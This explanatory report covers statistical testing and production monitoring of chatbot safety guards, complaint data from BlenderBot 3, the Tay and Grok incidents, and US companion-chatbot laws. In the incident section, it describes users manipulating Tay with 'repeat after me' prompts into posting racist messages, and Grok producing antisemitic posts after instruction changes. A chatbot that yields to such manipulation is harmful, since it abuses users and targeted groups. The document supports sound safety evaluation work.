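The best guarded version of BlenderBot gave acceptable replies in 170 of 180 hostile conversations, or 94.4%. Another 180 conversations of the same kind would probably have given a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of tests. Wilson's formula for the range is:

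(*p* + *z*<sup>2</sup> / 2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n* + *z*<sup>2</sup> / 4*n*<sup>2</sup>)) / (1 + *z*<sup>2</sup> / *n*)

Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of conversations, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.944 and *n* = 180, this gives (0.955 ± 0.035) / 1.021, or about 90% to 97%. The true failure rate could be as low as 3% or as high as 10%. The interval accounts only for chance variation in which conversations entered the test, not for attacks that the testers never thought of.

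A team comparing two versions can learn more by running both on the same conversations and looking at those where only one failed. BlenderBot failed in 23 of the 180 conversations with the ordinary classifier and in 10 with the adversarially trained one, but these totals don't show how many conversations both versions failed in. If they never failed in the same one, the split between them is 23 to 10, and two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about 3.5% of the time. If the first version also failed in all ten conversations where the second did, the split is 13 to 0, which would happen by chance about once in 4,000 tests. The difference is probably real in either case.

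Testing on ordinary conversations requires a much larger sample, because bad replies are rarer. If a share *r* of replies is bad, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent replies is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 3 / *n*, a result called the rule of three.

| Replies tested, with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate | Bad replies a day at that rate, out of ten million |
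|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |

Finding no bad replies in a test of 3,000 does not rule out 10,000 bad replies a day in use. OpenAI estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol produces about 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns. At that rate, about 77% of tests of this size would find no violations.

### What to record after launch

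Few teams can have people judge 300,000 replies before every update, so most also need to look for rare failures in real use. The easiest thing to record is how often each guard acts, counted separately for each rule, language and model version. Operators should also save samples of blocked and passed replies, and count complaints.

| Sign of trouble | Likely fault | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The repetition rule fires three times as often after an update | The new model loops more, or its sampling settings aren't reaching it | Compare the settings the model receives before and after the update |
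| The offensiveness classifier almost never fires in one language | It can't judge that language, or replies in it bypass the check | Send it known bad replies in that language |
| A guard stops firing altogether | The software no longer calls it, or it is timing out | Send a known bad reply through the live system |
| Most replies in the blocked sample are harmless | The threshold is too low, or the classifier misreads a topic or dialect | Group the false alarms by topic and wording |
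| The passed sample contains bad replies | The threshold is too high, or the policy omits that kind of harm | Look at the scores of the missed replies |
| More users write "you just said that", but the repetition rule fires as usual | The chatbot repeats itself in different words | Compare the meanings of its replies |

A guard may fire less often because the model has improved or because the guard has stopped working. To tell which, the operator can send a few known bad replies through the live guard every hour. This would also reveal an outage in a system like Microsoft's Azure filter, which lets replies through when it is unavailable.

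An alarm on how often a rule fires has to allow for ordinary variation. Suppose a rule fires on 0.2% of replies, and the chatbot sends 50,000 replies an hour in English. The rule would fire about 100 times an hour, and chance alone would typically move that count by about 10, the square root of 100. A count of 115 is therefore unremarkable, but 150 calls for investigation. In a language with 500 replies an hour, the rule would fire about once an hour, so even a doubling could take most of a day to detect. Real counts vary more than this because one user can trigger a rule many times, so it helps to compare each hour with the same hour in earlier weeks.

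Releasing an update to a small share of users first limits the damage if the update is faulty. In a service that sends ten million replies a day, 1% of the traffic still provides 100,000 replies to compare with the old version's.

#### Sampling the replies that passed

Reviewers can measure the guard's precision from the blocked sample, but they need the passed sample to find what it misses. Reading only the passed replies that scored just below the threshold may save time, but it can give a badly wrong estimate of how many bad replies the guard misses.

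Suppose a classifier passes a million replies in a day. Of these, 10,000 scored close to the threshold and 990,000 scored low. Reviewers read 500 from each group and find 20 bad replies among those close to the threshold and one among the low scorers.

| Group | Bad replies in the sample | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the threshold | 20 of 500 | 400 |
| Low scores | 1 of 500 | 1,980 |

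The low-scoring group probably contains most of the missed replies because it is much larger. The estimate for this group is very uncertain, since one bad reply in a sample of 500 is consistent with a total of anywhere from about 50 to 11,000 bad replies. The operator would need to read more of these replies, or combine samples from several weeks, before drawing conclusions.

Reading samples means reading private conversations. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that Meta planned to remove identifying details before releasing any conversations, and that users could opt out of sharing theirs.

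#### What complaints miss

BlenderBot 3 also provides unusually good evidence about user complaints. Meta opened it to adults in the United States in August 2022, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each message. At first, users flagged 0.16% of its replies as rude or inappropriate, according to Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022). After 260,000 replies, the company reported that users had flagged 0.11% as inappropriate, 1.36% as nonsensical and 1% as off-topic, though only a quarter of participants had given feedback.

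A later analysis covered 2.76 million replies up to mid-November. Users had flagged 0.10% of them as inappropriate, but paid raters judged 1.1% of a sample inappropriate. The raters also judged 45.8% of the flagged replies to be good. These figures suggest that users reported at most about 5% of the inappropriate replies.

The complaint rate also did not reliably show where the problem was worst. The developers called a conversation adversarial if the safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages.

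| | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Replies users flagged as inappropriate | 0.099% | 0.104% |
| Replies raters judged inappropriate | 0.59% | 2.4% |

Raters found inappropriate replies four times as often in adversarial conversations as in others, but users flagged replies at almost the same rate in both, so an operator that relied on complaints would have missed the difference. People who are trying to provoke a chatbot may have little reason to complain when they succeed.

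The feedback form also lacked an option for repetition, although raters judged 1.4% of the chatbot's replies repetitive. Its choices were off-topic, nonsensical, rude, spam and "other". A "repeats itself" option would have given the developers a direct, if incomplete, count of the repetitive replies their checks missed.

### Tay, BlenderBot 3 and Grok

Microsoft's Tay seems to have had no effective check on its finished posts. BlenderBot 3 had several working guards, but they missed some replies. The tests that xAI ran on Grok before release did not cover a later change to its instructions.

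Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and suspended it within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 posts. Users got it to post racist and sexist messages, often by telling it to "repeat after me". Tay had prewritten answers for some sensitive topics, but these couldn't stop it from repeating whatever else users typed. An output classifier could have checked the repeated text before Tay posted it, although the classifiers of 2016 would have missed some of it. Miller and colleagues, in a 2017 analysis cited by Xu and colleagues, argue that developers should plan for attacks on a chatbot that learns from its users.

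Tay also showed the need for a repetition rule. On 30 March, Microsoft accidentally put it back online during testing, and it began posting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second. The message reached the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. A rule that compared each post with the previous one could have caught the second copy.

BlenderBot 3 had much more protection. Shuster and colleagues report that, besides the classifier that checked users' messages and its own replies, it had a list of unsafe keywords and prewritten replies about self-harm and medical issues such as covid. Raters judged 1.1% of its replies inappropriate, compared with 10.3% of the human messages. The 1.1% counts only replies that got past all of these guards, so it doesn't measure how many bad replies the guards stopped.

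In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler after two changes to its instructions. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added a line telling the chatbot to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* Late on 7 July, a separate software update added outdated instructions. According to xAI, these told Grok not to be afraid of offending people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot on X.

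xAI said it normally tests both the model and its instructions before release. But the update changed the instructions the model received, so users got a chatbot that the company hadn't tested. xAI didn't mention an output classifier in its explanation, and if there was one, it didn't stop the posts.

Even a short test with hostile messages after the update would probably have revealed the problem, because the new instructions told Grok to copy the tone of hostile users. Monitoring could also have shortened the incident. xAI noticed the bad posts on the morning of 8 July but didn't disable Grok until that afternoon. A rise in a classifier's firing rate could have triggered an alarm overnight, and an automatic rule could have restored the previous instructions while staff investigated. Afterwards, the company said it had added more monitoring and pre-release checks.

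### Laws on chatbot replies in the United States

Several American states now regulate chatbot replies, mainly to protect children and people at risk of suicide. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve states with laws on companion chatbots. The table adds two laws signed after the article appeared.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Main requirements |
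|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Self-harm safeguards, crisis referrals, protections for minors |
| Earlier New York law | In force | Disclosure that the chatbot is AI, crisis referrals |
| Hawaii SB 3001 | In force | The same, with protections for minors |
| New York S9051B | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Ban on twelve kinds of companion feature for users under 18 |
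| Laws in nine other states | Start during 2027 | Disclosure, crisis referrals and, except in Rhode Island, protections for minors |
| California SB 1119 | Signed; main testing duties start on 1 July 2027 | Risk assessments, independent audits, time limits for minors, alerts to parents |

The nine other states are Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington.

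California's SB 243 applies to chatbots that can sustain a relationship with a user over many conversations. An operator must have a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service, and publish the details on its website, according to Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law* (2025). For users it knows to be minors, the operator must take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images and replies that tell the minor to engage in sexual conduct. At least every three hours, it must also remind them that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break (California Legislature, *CA SB243*). A user harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, according to Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026*.

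From 1 July 2027, California's *Business and Professions Code section 22603* also requires operators to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Each report must include the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and a description of the operator's protocols. The office will publish data from the reports.

These counts will be hard to interpret. A company could report few referrals because few of its users were in danger or because its detector missed most of them. The law doesn't require companies to report the number of conversations, the detector's recall or its false-alarm rate, and it limits the report to the listed items. A company that wants to know whether its safeguard works will still have to sample conversations the detector didn't flag.

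#### New testing duties in California

SB 1119, signed on 10 September 2026, comes closer to requiring a proper test. According to a summary the California Legislature wrote before the bill became law, an operator must assess the risks of a new or "substantially modified" companion chatbot before releasing it. The assessment must summarise the results of any tests for each harm that the law covers. Independent auditors will then check whether the operator has complied. The law's effect may depend on what counts as a substantial modification, since Grok's failure came from a few lines of instructions, with no change to the model.

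The law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT. If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, its operator will have to alert the parents (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). That makes false alarms more serious, because an alert about a harmless message could reveal something private to a parent.

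Operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors, as Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law*. An operator that gives everyone these protections should also measure false alarms on adult conversations, since the stricter guards will apply there.

#### Rules that an offensiveness classifier doesn't cover

New York's law of October 2026 covers much more than offensive text. According to Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, its twelve categories include promoting suicide and describing sexually explicit conduct, but also simulated emotions, flattery and personal opinions. Another restricts the use of something a child confided earlier. A reply such as "I missed you, and you're my favourite person to talk to" could fall under this law, but a classifier for insults and threats would pass it. An operator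 will need to change the model's instructions or training, and then test for these replies separately.

Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that the possible penalties include damages, closure of the chatbot and destruction of data. New York's attorney general can sue.

Some guards described earlier could also help operators comply with other states' laws. Washington's law will require operators to prevent a chatbot from expressly telling any user that it is human, and Viola's filter for claims to have a human life would be a useful starting point. Colorado's law restricts claims to be a licensed professional, including a doctor, dietitian or lawyer, and a filter for false credentials could help there.

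Connecticut's standard is much harder to test. Most of the laws require "reasonable measures" against harmful replies to minors. Tobey and colleagues point out that Connecticut's law forbids offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. A test with no failures in 3,000 replies can help show that an operator took reasonable measures, but it can't show that the chatbot is incapable of a harmful reply.

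The main requirements in these laws don't cover repetition or ordinary insults to adults. Many of the laws also exempt chatbots that serve business purposes or other narrow functions. But an operator can face legal action without breaking a companion chatbot law. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer-protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults.
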